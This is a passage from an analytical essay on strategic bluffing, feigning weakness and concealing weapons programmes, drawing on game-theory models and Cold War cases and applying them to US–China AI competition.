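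Debs and Monteiro also solved a longer game, in which the target can try again and an attack only delays it for a set number of periods. If states value each period at nine-tenths of the one before, and the other figures stay the same, deterring the target takes a detection rate of 97.5% instead of 75%. The required rate is higher because an undetected success brings the target 0.4 in every later period, about 4 in total, so even a 2.5% chance of it is worth 0.1.

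The deterrer could try to buy the target off in this longer game, but generous terms would give the deterrer another reason to attack, since a successful war would spare it the payments. If an attack would set the target back only briefly, the deterrer may decide that attacking isn't worthwhile and let the target arm.

### Which AI investments are hidden?

The model suits covert nuclear programmes, where one large project either exists or doesn't. Applying it to AI requires inference, and the detection rates that follow are judgements rather than measurements.

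The chance that a rival detects an AI investment depends on the type of investment. It is probably close to 100% for the construction of a very large data centre, because the site shows up in satellite images and takes a long time to build. Such a site is more like the visible arms in Jackson and Morelli's model than like the target's secret move. An improved training algorithm is much harder to detect, because a small group of researchers can devise one without building anything. The chance that a rival learns of it in time may be well below 50%.

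Secret training runs fall in between. A run needs many chips, and analysts may know exactly where those chips are without knowing what they are being used for. Even a rival that knew about the run might not know whether it had worked. This fits the second interpretation of mixing, in which rivals can see the spending but not whether the research succeeded.

The model also implies that different investments need different levels of detection. Its condition for peace amounts to a detection rate of at least 1 − k/g, where k is the cost of the investment and g is what the state gains from it. If a data centre costs half of what the state gains from it, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter the state from building it. If an algorithm costs a twentieth of what the state gains, the chance has to be 95%. Algorithms are likely to be harder to detect than data centres and also to need more reliable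 detection. A state whose construction sites are constantly watched would therefore have good reason to move its secret effort into research.

Counting chips still helps, because an algorithm is worth less to a state that has too few chips to run it at scale. A low count puts some limit on g even if the algorithm stays secret. But the limit may not be very reassuring when the rival already has a lot of compute.

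The harm from an attack varies just as widely. A strike on a rival's data centres could start a war between nuclear powers, whose harm might far outweigh any gain from AI. In the model, the target then arms and the deterrer tolerates it.

Sabotage and cyberattacks cost less, though Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would work. If the cost of an attack in the worked example falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the target arms only 40% of the time, and the chance of an attack falls from 67% to 60%. But half of the attacks hit a target that has not armed, up from a quarter. Low-cost sabotage could therefore discourage secret AI programmes somewhat, but also do a much larger share of its damage to states that don't have one.

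### Where the model fits AI badly

In Debs and Monteiro's model, only the target arms. But the United States and China are both investing heavily in AI, and each could see itself as the deterrer. In Meirowitz and colleagues' model, both sides can arm in secret, but they fight over the prize and cannot attack earlier to stop a programme.

The basic model also lets the target decide only once. The longer game relaxes this limit, but it still treats arming as a single step that is either complete or not. AI laboratories make many smaller advances, and a rival may struggle to decide which would justify an attack.

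The assumption that warnings are never false fits AI poorly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that belief alone that an adversary is months from a breakthrough can destabilise international politics, because rivals will act on rumours. If false alarms are possible, a deterrer might attack an unarmed state whether or not it had received a warning, and a high detection rate would no longer guarantee peace.

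The model also assumes that the deterrer knows how much the target would gain by arming. With AI, nobody knows this with any precision. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two states that must decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, without knowing whether or when it can be built, or which of them is better able to build it. If both sides overestimate what superintelligence would bring, the target has more reason to arm and the deterrer has more reason to attack, even if the technology later falls short of their expectations.

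A state may not know how strong its AI has made it. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that can pay to find out its strength before it receives an offer, such as by running secret exercises or weapons tests. Its rival can't see whether it has done so. A natural AI equivalent would be privately testing what a new model can do in a cyberattack. The two sides settle without learning anything if the tests are very expensive, but if they are very cheap, the state always runs them and fights if it turns out to be stronger than the offer assumes.

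The risk of war is highest when the tests are moderately expensive, because the rival then can't tell whether the state has run them. If the state's strength is very uncertain and war would do fairly little damage, the rival may make a low offer that only a state that had learned it was weak would accept. A state that hasn't run the tests rejects the offer and fights, even though the results might have persuaded it to accept.

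## Claiming a lead one does not have

A state that bluffs about its strength hopes to get the terms a stronger state would get. In the earlier $100 example, a weak B settles for $10, but A will pay B $50 if A believes B is strong. Words alone won't achieve this, so a bluffing state usually has to show something real, such as an aircraft or a rocket, that leads its rival to overestimate its strength.

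When a state claims a lead it does not have, its rival may see through the bluff, which leaves the state with less credibility in its next dispute, or believe it and arm in response. Suppose exposure would cost a weak state, B, $20 in later disputes. A bluff that gains B $40 if it succeeds is then worth trying if its chance of success is above one in three. But if a rival that believes the bluff also arms, and this later costs B $30, success is worth only $10 and its chance has to be above two in three.

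Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, suggests that the United States might hint at weapons it doesn't have to complicate an enemy's planning or make it spend money on defences. He thinks poorly understood areas of science could suit this purpose, and AI seems to be one of them.

### Bombers, rockets and a satellite

Mahnken writes that at the 1955 Aviation Day parade, the Soviet air force flew its small fleet of M-4 bombers past in a way that made it look much larger. The bombers were real, and observers were misled only if they assumed there were many more.

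Soviet rocket threats may have had some effect even before Moscow had a tested rocket that could carry them out. When Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956, Moscow threatened to use missiles. One of its models couldn't reach England, and the one that could had not yet been flight-tested. In a memoir released by the U.S. Department of Defense, a former intelligence analyst recalls hearing from a British officer that two of four squadrons flew home because of the threat. The account is weak evidence because it is second-hand and was given years later.

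In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a warhead to another continent. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told the American publisher William Randolph Hearst Jr. that replacing an ICBM's warhead with instruments turned it into a satellite launcher. Anyone could confirm that Sputnik was in orbit, which was good evidence that the missile worked but gave no indication of how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

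Khrushchev never said how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had, but his wording about their production grew steadily bolder. *Soviet Propaganda Treatment of the USSR's Strategic Rocket Capability* (1959), a report by the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, the US agency that monitored foreign media, tracked the changes.

| Date | Khrushchev on Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| November 1957 | The Soviet Union was the first to "produce" one |
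| November 1958 | Production "successfully set up" |
| January 1959 | "Serial" production "organized" |
| February 1959 | "Serial" production "mastered" |

A visiting Soviet engineer told the *New York Times* that "serial" meant a stage between prototypes and mass production, though the word may suggest a busy assembly line. Official Soviet translators soon changed the English word to "volume". The American analysts thought the sequence suggested progress to higher stages of production, as Khrushchev presumably intended. They could do little to check this because Soviet publications gave almost no technical details of actual weapons.

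Some private claims went further. According to a CIA (1959) compilation, a Soviet contact named Usachev told an American delegate at the United Nations in November 1957 that the Soviet Union already had enough ICBMs to destroy the United States. Moscow had announced its first ICBM test less than three months earlier.

Khrushchev also answered doubters by proposing a "peaceful rocket contest" like a rifle-shooting match, according to Time's *Shooting Match*. Even a Soviet win would have shown only how well one rocket flew, although the proposal sounded like an offer of proof.

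Khrushchev was careful not to claim too much. *Khrushchev on Nuclear Strategy* (Gallagher and Southard, 1960), a CIA study of his statements since 1957, found that he had never claimed a decisive advantage, one that would let the Soviet Union win a general war on acceptable terms. He often admitted that his own country would suffer great losses in such a war. Even so, the study opens by treating the rapid growth of Soviet ICBM capabilities as a fact.

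### Berlin and the end of the bluff

In November 1958 Khrushchev demanded that American, British and French forces leave West Berlin within six months. Some American officers had talked of breaking through to the city with tanks if East Germany blocked the way. Khrushchev told Senator Hubert Humphrey that the Soviet Union had tanks too, and rockets it could fire from its own territory. That autumn he said the Soviet Union could wipe out Turkey in 15 minutes and Italy in two hours.

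The threats to Europe had some substance, because the Soviet Union did have shorter-range missiles. The columnist Walter Lippmann, who interviewed Khrushchev in October 1958, thought Khrushchev's confidence rested on them. Lippmann heard nothing to suggest that Khrushchev thought his long-range missiles had broken the stalemate with the United States.

Khrushchev had a defensive motive as well. In February 1959 he warned that a state that believed its adversary couldn't strike its territory might be tempted to start a war while the moment was favourable. He was talking about American generals who said, correctly, that the Soviet Union had few ICBMs, and he had good reason to want nobody to believe them.

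Khrushchev also exaggerated his willingness to fight. *MAD, not Marx* (Craig and Radchenko, 2018) uses Soviet archives to show that by early 1956 he had concluded that nuclear war was unwinnable, and it describes his later threats over Berlin and elsewhere as a policy of bluster. His six-month deadline for Western forces to leave West Berlin passed, and they stayed.

American spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956, but there could be missile sites where they had not flown. Satellites, which began returning film in August 1960, covered far more ground. By September 1961 their photographs had helped American analysts conclude that the Soviet Union had only a small number of ICBMs, far fewer than in earlier forecasts.

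Senior officials had reached a similar view months before. Roswell Gilpatric, then deputy secretary of defense, later told WGBH, a public broadcaster, that by February or March 1961 they knew the "missile gap" was really in America's favour. The White House was very embarrassed when his superior, Robert McNamara, told reporters this. The new president, John F. Kennedy, had helped to spread the idea that the Soviet Union was ahead. *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958* (Kennedy, 1958) warned of a "missile-lag period" that would be most dangerous between 1960 and 1964.

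On 21 October 1961, with Khrushchev again pressing over Berlin, Gilpatric made the American advantage fully public in a speech to business leaders that Kennedy had approved. Time's *Our Real Strength* quotes him as saying that the United States had 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles, including short-range ones. He also said that after a Soviet surprise attack, it could still strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in that attack. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*, he said that the speech concerned both Berlin and American discussions with NATO allies.

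Mahnken treats the decision whether to expose a bluff as a separate dilemma. If a government that has seen through a bluff keeps quiet, its allies may remain frightened, but if it speaks, the bluffer learns that its weakness is known and has more reason to correct it quickly. The Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, responded to Gilpatric by accusing the United States of preparing a surprise attack. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the ICBM shortage that Washington had exposed.

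### Did it pay?

Khrushchev's bluff about missiles probably gained him some prestige and a few years in which the West treated the Soviet Union more like an equal. It may also have saved money. In January 1960 he proposed large cuts in the armed forces, arguing that missiles made up for them, and that argument was easier to make while foreigners believed his claims about them. But he didn't get West Berlin, the largest concession he sought.

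*Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965), the classic study of the episode, distinguishes what Soviet leaders threatened to do from what they could have done. Frequent threats made the difference easier for others to notice. Time's *The Cold War* quotes a Bonn newspaper that dismissed one set of Malinovsky's threats as "routine stage thunder".

It is harder to say whether the bluff provoked the American build-up. It helped politicians like Kennedy argue for more missiles. But Sputnik and the ICBM test were real, and they would have alarmed Washington even if Khrushchev had said nothing. The build-up also continued after American officials knew they were ahead. In the same speech that exposed the bluff, Gilpatric announced that the United States had sped up deliveries of Polaris missile submarines and enlarged its capacity to build Minuteman ICBMs. He justified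 this by citing likely future improvements in Soviet forces, not their current strength.

So Khrushchev's bluff was probably one of several causes of the American build-up, and perhaps not the main one. The result was still bad for Moscow, because the United States could afford to respond to the threat he described, and did. An American intelligence estimate in the U.S. State Department archive put the number of operational Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1964 at 205 to 235, when the United States had several times as many.

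### When the stronger side exaggerates

The United States planned a bluff of its own in the 1980s. In four tests called the Homing Overlay Experiment, the Army was testing an interceptor designed to destroy a missile warhead by colliding with it. If the interceptor narrowly missed, the testers would blow up the target so that Soviet observers would think the interceptor had hit it. The plan was meant to influence how the Soviets saw American missile defences, and thereby to influence arms control talks.

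The first two interceptors missed by too much for the trick to work, and the Defense Department dropped the plan before the third test. Mahnken gives several reasons. After two misses, it would have been hard to present the system as reliable. If the Soviet Union had found out, it might have begun to doubt other American technology, which it generally thought highly of. The deception was also difficult to manage and took up staff time.

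The third test failed too, but in June 1984 the fourth interceptor hit its target. The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an article by the Army's historians, describes it as the first successful interception of this type. In 1993 the *New York Times* alleged that officials had rigged the test. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says* reports that the allegation came from four unnamed former officials. They said that a wider programme of deception had helped persuade Moscow to spend tens of billions of dollars on countermeasures, and that false information had also reached Congress and helped win funding.

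The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, investigated and concluded in *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) that the 1984 hit was genuine. The collision, not an explosive charge, had destroyed the target, and the interceptor had found it with its own infrared sensor, not a homing beacon. But the testers had made the target easier for the sensor to detect, which GAO considered reasonable given doubts about how well the sensor would perform. The Defense Department had not told Congress about this change or the deception plan.

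The hit was never faked, so it can't have fooled anyone. But Soviet leaders took American missile defence very seriously, and Mahnken quotes their ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, on how convinced they were of America's technical potential. America's technical reputation would have made a bluff easy to believe, but it also gave the United States more to lose from exposure than a state with a poor reputation.

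### What governments claim about AI

American leaders say openly that their country is ahead in AI. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the United States was the leader in AI and intended to remain so. Rendall and colleagues note that in September 2026 President Donald Trump said the country was "leading China, and all others", and would continue to do so.

Chinese claims are more modest. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told a Politburo meeting that China had to recognise its gaps in AI and redouble its efforts. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state newspaper China Daily, reports that the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed to about 3%, from 15% earlier in the year. It quotes Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, who puts China two to three months behind.

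The American claim to lead in released models is true, and China Daily's figures also show an American lead, so none of this is a bluff like Khrushchev's. The 3% figure could still mislead, because models with similar test scores can differ greatly in what they can do, and because the figure excludes anything American developers have not released. China Daily took the figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, a foreign research firm, so readers abroad are more likely to trust it than one from a Chinese ministry.

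Trump's claim could reassure voters, attract investors and encourage allies to buy American systems. If Beijing believed it could never catch up, it might also accept worse terms in a dispute. China Daily's claim could help Chinese companies win foreign customers and could persuade other governments that export controls on China have failed. Claiming near-parity is also safer than claiming a lead, because it is harder to disprove and less likely to frighten anyone. Xi's admission that China is behind gives officials a reason to work harder.

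### What others can and cannot test

A state can't overstate the abilities of a model it has released for long. China Daily reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed about 85 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 30 days on one platform that gives developers access to many models. With that much use, developers would soon notice if the model performed much worse than its advertised scores suggest.

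A government can use a released model to bluff about its other models, much as the Soviet Union used real bombers in 1955 to give a false impression of its whole fleet. It could publish an excellent model and hint that its secret ones were far better. Rivals could test the published model but not the secret ones.

A state could also stage a demonstration of an unreleased model. It might choose a problem it knew the model could solve, leave out failed attempts, or have experts quietly help. The result could be as genuine as the 1984 interception and still lead rivals to overestimate how well the system would perform without such help.

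Military AI offers even more room for bluffing. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin used digital animations in a televised speech to unveil several new Russian nuclear weapons. A leader could present an AI system for cyberattacks or air defence in the same way. If rivals asked for proof, the government could reply that a demonstration would show them how to defeat the system. That might well be true, so rivals would learn little from a refusal.

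Satellites helped end the missile bluff because long-range missiles needed launch sites that could be photographed from space. They can also help expose a bluff that depends on huge numbers of chips, but a bluff about a secret algorithm could last until an insider leaked the truth or the state had to use the algorithm it claimed to have.

### Would an AI bluff bring on the race or the attack?

The main objection to bluffing about AI is that a rival may believe the bluff and respond in the ways it was meant to prevent, by speeding up its own programme or attacking before the supposed lead grows.

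The risk of attack depends on whether a state claims to have a capability already or to be close to getting it. Khrushchev said he already had weapons that could hit back, and a rival who believed him had a strong reason not to attack. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the deterrer attacks to stop its rival from gaining a capability. A state that says it is a few months from superintelligence is therefore much more likely to provoke a preventive attack than one that says its AI can already protect its missiles. But rivals may treat the two claims alike, because they may expect a country that leads in AI today to be much further ahead next year, especially if AI is doing more of the research.

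Nuclear powers seem unlikely to go to open war over such a claim, and sabotage or a faster race seems more plausible. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state that starts a race may be overtaken. This is a particular danger for a state that bluffs from behind, because a rival with far more chips can respond faster than the bluffer can make its claim true.

A leader that exaggerates runs a different risk, which is that a rival may respond by building something useful. Mahnken describes how the Soviet Union built the expensive MiG-25 interceptor in response to fast, high-flying American aircraft, most of which never entered service. He doubts that the United States could wear China down in this way, because China's economy is much stronger than the Soviet Union's was. The tactic also suits AI poorly, because an interceptor is largely wasted if the bombers it was built to stop never come,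 while a country that builds data centres in response to an imaginary threat can still use them.

The objection is weaker if both sides are already building as fast as they can, since another boast can't speed them up much. It is also weaker in a short crisis. Khrushchev needed people to believe him for years, which gave the United States time to build missiles and launch satellites. A state that needs to deter an attack for only two weeks might get away with a false claim about its AI, because its rival could neither check the claim nor train a better model in time. But the rival could still launch a cyberattack in that time, and a frightening claim might persuade it to.

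## When a strong state gains by looking weak

A strong state could get better terms by proving its strength, but strong states sometimes hide what they have. A rival that learns it faces a strong opponent may prepare for the fight, which makes the strong state less likely to win. Fearon listed surprise attack among the motives for concealment, and Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, worked out when a strong state would give up better terms to keep the advantage of surprise.

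### A modest demand

Suppose A and B are again dividing $100, and only B knows whether it is strong or weak. B makes a single demand, which A accepts or rejects. If A rejects it, they fight, but A can first pay $15 to prepare by mobilising more forces. Preparation cuts a strong B's chance of winning from 70% to 40%, and a weak B's from 30% to 25%.

Preparing is therefore worth $30 to A against a strong B and only $5 against a weak one. Let s and w be the amounts by which preparation lowers a strong and a weak B's chances, and k its cost, all as fractions of the prize. A prepares only if it puts the probability that B is strong above

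(k − w) / (s − w) = (0.15 − 0.05) / (0.30 − 0.05) = 40%.

If war also costs each side $10, A will concede up to $65 when it is certain that B is strong, but only up to $56 when it thinks there is a 40% chance of that. A strong B can demand either amount. A can't always agree to $65, because a weak B would then demand it too. In Slantchev's solution, A rejects the $65 demand about 26% of the time and prepares before it fights.

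| B's demand | What A does | Average for a strong B | Average for a weak B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $56 | Accepts | $56 | $56 |
| $65 | Accepts 74% of the time, otherwise prepares and fights | $56 | $52 |

A weak B always makes the modest demand. A strong B does equally well whether or not it makes that demand, so it sometimes pretends to be weak. If A starts out thinking that B is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong B makes the modest demand two-thirds of the time. That is just often enough that, after seeing a modest demand, A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is strong.

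With these numbers the modest demand always brings peace, so B never surprises A. It gives up $9 to avoid the risk of fighting a prepared opponent. Surprise matters when a strong B would rather fight than accept the modest deal. Suppose a strong B wins 90% of the time against an unprepared A and 70% against a prepared one, while a weak B wins 20% and 15%. Preparation costs $10, and war costs each side $5. The modest demand is then about $48, but a strong B expects $85 from fighting an unprepared A. It is trying to lure A into a war, so it will make the modest demand only if A is fairly likely to reject it (at least 45% of the time, in this case).

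A larger reward for surprise can make feigning weakness rarer. If a strong B in the first example beats an unprepared A 80% of the time instead of 70%, A has more to lose by being unprepared, so it prepares once it thinks there is a 29% chance that B is strong. A strong B then feigns weakness only 40% of the time.

Slantchev suspects that this puts democracies at a disadvantage, because open debate shows how willing they are to fight. In the first example, a weak B that couldn't hide its weakness would get $40 instead of $56. A strong B that always revealed itself would face at least a 50% chance of war when it asked for $65, since A would have to reject that demand more often to deter a weak B from making it.

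### China enters Korea

Slantchev's main case is the Korean War. By late September 1950, American-led United Nations (UN) forces had routed the North Korean army, and Washington had to decide whether to cross the 38th parallel and unify the country. American officials thought China was very unlikely to intervene, largely because they saw few of the preparations it would need to fight. China had not mobilised its economy or readied Beijing for air raids. It had issued warnings, but mostly through state media and a diplomatic channel that the Americans distrusted. It had also indicated that South Korean troops could cross the parallel if the Americans stayed south of it, a modest demand that a weak state might make.

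In late November the American command still estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese troops were in Korea, facing more than 440,000 UN troops. On 24 November General Douglas MacArthur launched an offensive meant to get his soldiers home by Christmas. But China had secretly moved more than 300,000 troops into the country, and their counterattack shattered the offensive. The Chinese troops had marched over mountain roads and camouflaged themselves by day. If a unit had to move in daylight and aircraft appeared, every man had to stand still, and officers could shoot anyone who didn't.

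The strategist Thomas Schelling found it hard to explain why China sent its army into Korea secretly. If China had sent a large force openly and early, the UN might have stopped around Pyongyang, whereas a secret army couldn't deter anyone. Slantchev argues that deploying openly was risky. It might have stopped the Americans, but if they were set on unifying Korea, it would have exposed Chinese troops to American bombers and given the US time to send more forces.

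The case is an imperfect test. Slantchev acknowledges that by the time Mao Zedong decided to intervene, perhaps only open Soviet support could have deterred Washington. Some historians also think China wanted to fight, which would be enough to explain its secrecy, though Slantchev disputes their view.

Whatever China's exact motives, American officials wrongly concluded that it was weak. They reasoned that a determined China would have made some sacrifice to prove its resolve, and they saw no sign of one. A state that feigns weakness also makes it harder for itself to judge its rival's strength, because it can't treat the rival's confidence as a sign of hidden strength when it has worked to create that confidence.

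### Silence when proof is free

Slantchev's result depends on B being unable to prove its strength easily. If B could do so when it made its demand, it could ask for $65 and A would pay. Lindsey (2015) points this out in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* and gives examples of commanders who had such proof. In 1862, during the American Civil War, a Union officer at Munfordville, Kentucky, refused to surrender because he thought the Confederates were bluffing about their numbers. They let him ride along their lines and count the guns, and he surrendered.

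Lindsey then finds that free and honest proof would not always prevent war. In his model, both sides know the overall balance of forces, but only B knows how good one of its plans of attack is. For example, both sides might know what B could achieve by attacking from the north, but only B knows whether attacking from the south would work.

Suppose a strong B attacks from the south and wins 80% of the time if A guards the north and 40% if A guards the south. A weak B has no good plan for attacking from the south, so it attacks from the north and wins 40% of the time if A guards the south and 20% if A guards the north. If B proves whether it is strong or weak, A will guard the side B would attack from, and they will settle on terms that match B's odds of winning, with $40 for a strong B and $20 for a weak one.

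Now suppose war costs each state $10, and A, unsure whether B is strong or weak, guards each side half the time. A strong B expects $50 if it says nothing and attacks, more than the $40 it would get by proving its strength. A weak B expects $20 from doing the same, which is what it would get by admitting its weakness, so it sometimes attacks too. The weak B gains from being overestimated because A diverts troops to guard against a plan that B doesn't have. A could prevent war by offering $30 at the start, but it won't if it thinks a strong B is unlikely enough.

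Lindsey's example of a strong state keeping quiet is the 1991 Gulf War. The United States was open about its troop numbers but hid its plan to go around the Iraqi army through the western desert. American planners expected about 10,000 casualties from a direct assault on Kuwait and 3,000 to 5,000 from the desert route. The United States could easily have proved that the route was usable, because most of the satellite navigation receivers its forces used were commercial models and Iraq could have sent a few vehicles into the desert to test the ground. But Iraq would then have moved its best troops, which were waiting in Kuwait.

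In 1756 France benefited from looking stronger than it was. It had dropped any plan to invade Britain across the English Channel but kept pretending to prepare for an invasion. Britain greatly overestimated the threat and kept too many ships at home, and France then seized the weakly defended island of Minorca. France used exaggeration to misdirect an enemy's forces, whereas Khrushchev used it to win concessions.

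### What to reveal and what to conceal

Some capabilities, unlike a new tank, may become useless once the enemy knows about them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls these clandestine capabilities. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviets adapted, and the United States took years to recover some of the tracking ability it had lost.

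Green and Long propose that before revealing a capability, a state ask whether its rival could counter it and whether the state could replace it. Concealment makes most sense when the rival could easily counter the capability and the state could not replace it. East German intelligence sources described CANOPY WING, an American programme of the early 1980s meant to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so the United States had good reason to keep the programme secret.

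Disclosing a capability makes more sense when the state has other ways to do the same thing and the rival would be slow to respond. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States released intercepted Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about the attack. The release revealed that the United States could listen in, but it had other ways to do that, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their procedures.

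Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, apply the same two conditions to long peacetime rivalries and find that they fit the history of Cold War submarine hunting. Earlier scholars had mostly concluded that states have little reason to reveal clandestine capabilities. Green and Long think this is too strong, because a capability can't impress a rival that doesn't know about it. In a published exchange with them, *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) raise the risk of technology spreading. A state can't easily limit a disclosure to one rival, so a demonstration meant to impress Moscow might also show a third country what was worth building.

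States can sometimes reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were real, and apparently fed them false technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends this kind of partial disclosure, and adds that forces may use a weapon badly if secrecy has kept them from practising with it. Secrecy also leaves a state's own officials uninformed. One American wargamer told Green and Long that secret capabilities appeared in exercises as "magic pixie dust", which participants had to trust would work.

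Mahnken wants the United States to make selective disclosure a regular part of military policy. When deciding what to reveal, he would consider how quickly and cheaply a rival could respond, how much it cares about the capability, how well its bureaucracy would cope, and how soon the United States could field something better. He also sees value in revealing nearly obsolete systems, since they can still worry a rival. Total secrecy is also dangerous, because a rival unaware of American strength may be confident enough to start a war. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, summed up the Pentagon's approach: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

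### Software flaws and general ability

Secret knowledge of a software flaw is the AI capability most like CANOPY WING, because a rival that learns of the flaw can patch it. But each flaw is easier to replace if a state has an AI model that finds thousands of them, so that state could reveal a few to prove what it can do without losing much. It should be more careful with a technique that works against a whole class of systems, because it may not find another.

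If other countries' models will soon find a secret flaw, the state that knows about it may do best to use or disclose it while it still has some value. This resembles Mahnken's advice about nearly obsolete systems.

In Slantchev's model, the rival holds back only if preparing isn't worthwhile against a weak opponent, so looking weak probably won't discourage every kind of defence. If preparation in the first example cost $6 instead of $15, A would prepare once it thought there was a 4% chance that B was strong, and if it cost less than $5, A would always prepare. Governments have to patch known flaws anyway to keep out ordinary criminals. Feigning weakness in AI is more likely to discourage expensive precautions, such as disconnecting important networks or replacing old equipment.

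General ability is different, because learning how well a country's AI can reason or do engineering doesn't let a rival neutralise that ability. The rival can build more data centres or try to steal the model, but neither makes the existing model less capable. Under Green and Long's conditions, a state should usually let others see its general ability and keep its methods secret. A state that fears a preventive attack might still hide its general ability, even though disclosure wouldn't make its AI less capable.

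### Announced but withheld

In 2026 the leading American laboratories repeatedly announced powerful cyber capabilities while restricting access to them. In April Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave a group of companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to the model so they could secure important software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic also published a 244-page description of the model, its first for a model it wasn't selling. Tech Brew's *mythos continues to mystify* (2026) warned that rivals might have similar models within months.

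In August OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities", Li reported in *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026). At the end of September Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

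These companies gave safety as their reason and were not feigning weakness. But the effect was a little like the disclosure of stealth, since foreign governments learned what the models could do without getting to use them. Outsiders could also check part of Anthropic's announcement. Once a software maker has confirmed and fixed a flaw, anyone can examine it, and publishing it doesn't help attackers against updated systems. But the fix also takes the flaw away from every intelligence service that was secretly using it, including any in the United States.

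Governments revealed less about their own models. *'Act now'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away. An agency can give this warning whether or not it already has such a model.

Restricted access can also lead outsiders to underestimate a model they can test. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but let only a small group of testers use its strongest cyber capabilities. A foreign government that tested the public version would know from OpenAI's announcement that some cyber capability was missing, but it would have to guess how much.

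## Hiding a programme from a preventive attack

A state that builds a powerful new weapon goes through a period when a rival has reason to attack. Early on, the programme is too small to go to war over. Once the weapon works, the state can retaliate hard enough to deter an attack. In between, the rival can see the weapon coming and can still stop it, so the state wants to hide the programme, or at least make it look unfinished, until the weapon works.

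Most of the evidence comes from nuclear programmes. Vipin Narang, a political scientist, sorted them by strategy in his 2022 book *Seeking the Bomb*. Sprinters, such as the Soviet Union and China, put speed ahead of secrecy. Hiders work in secret and hope to finish a bomb before they are discovered. Sheltered pursuers have a powerful friend that tolerates the programme and helps protect it from attack. Hedgers develop the technology for civilian use and put off the decision to build a weapon. Hiding is the riskiest strategy, because a hider that is caught has neither a protector nor a bomb. By Narang's count, only South Africa has succeeded at it.

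States also switch strategies. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) points out that a hedger may start hiding if detection becomes less effective, and that a hider that expects exposure may start to sprint. It also explains that inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because producing either takes large plants or gives off detectable emissions, whereas the final work on a weapon needs only a small laboratory.

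### Israel and Iraq

Israel began building a reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, in the late 1950s with French help. It also built a plutonium extraction plant several storeys deep beneath the site. American spy planes photographed the construction in 1958, but the US government did not conclude it was a reactor until late 1960. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion then told parliament that the reactor was for peaceful research.

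American scientists visited Israel's Dimona nuclear site about once a year from 1961 to 1969 to check whether Israel was developing weapons there. Israel controlled the timing and route and kept the visits short (one in 1962 lasted about 45 minutes). The visitors never saw the plutonium plant and reported no sign of weapons work, although Israel had probably assembled its first crude devices by June 1967.

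Egypt was the most likely attacker. Its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had threatened war if Israel sought the bomb, and Egyptian jets flew over Dimona in May 1967. But Israel also needed American support, and the American visits to Dimona gave Washington a reason not to confront Israel over the programme. In 1969 President Richard Nixon privately accepted an undeclared Israeli bomb, and the visits stopped. Narang counts Israel as a sheltered pursuer, though it still had to hide much from its protector, the United States.

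Iraq had no such protector. On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a 40 MW research reactor that France had supplied, before it could start up. The reactor was easy to find because Iraq had declared it, French technicians worked there, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had access.

Iraq responded to the raid with a larger, covert programme. Its staff grew from about 400 to 7,000, according to a widely quoted estimate. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq had only been drifting towards a weapon before the raid, and that the raid made its leaders commit to one. Iraq switched from plutonium to enriched uranium and relied heavily on calutrons, electromagnetic machines that the United States had used in the 1940s and then largely abandoned. Calutrons were slow and wasteful, but foreign analysts weren't looking for them and export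 controls covered few of the parts.

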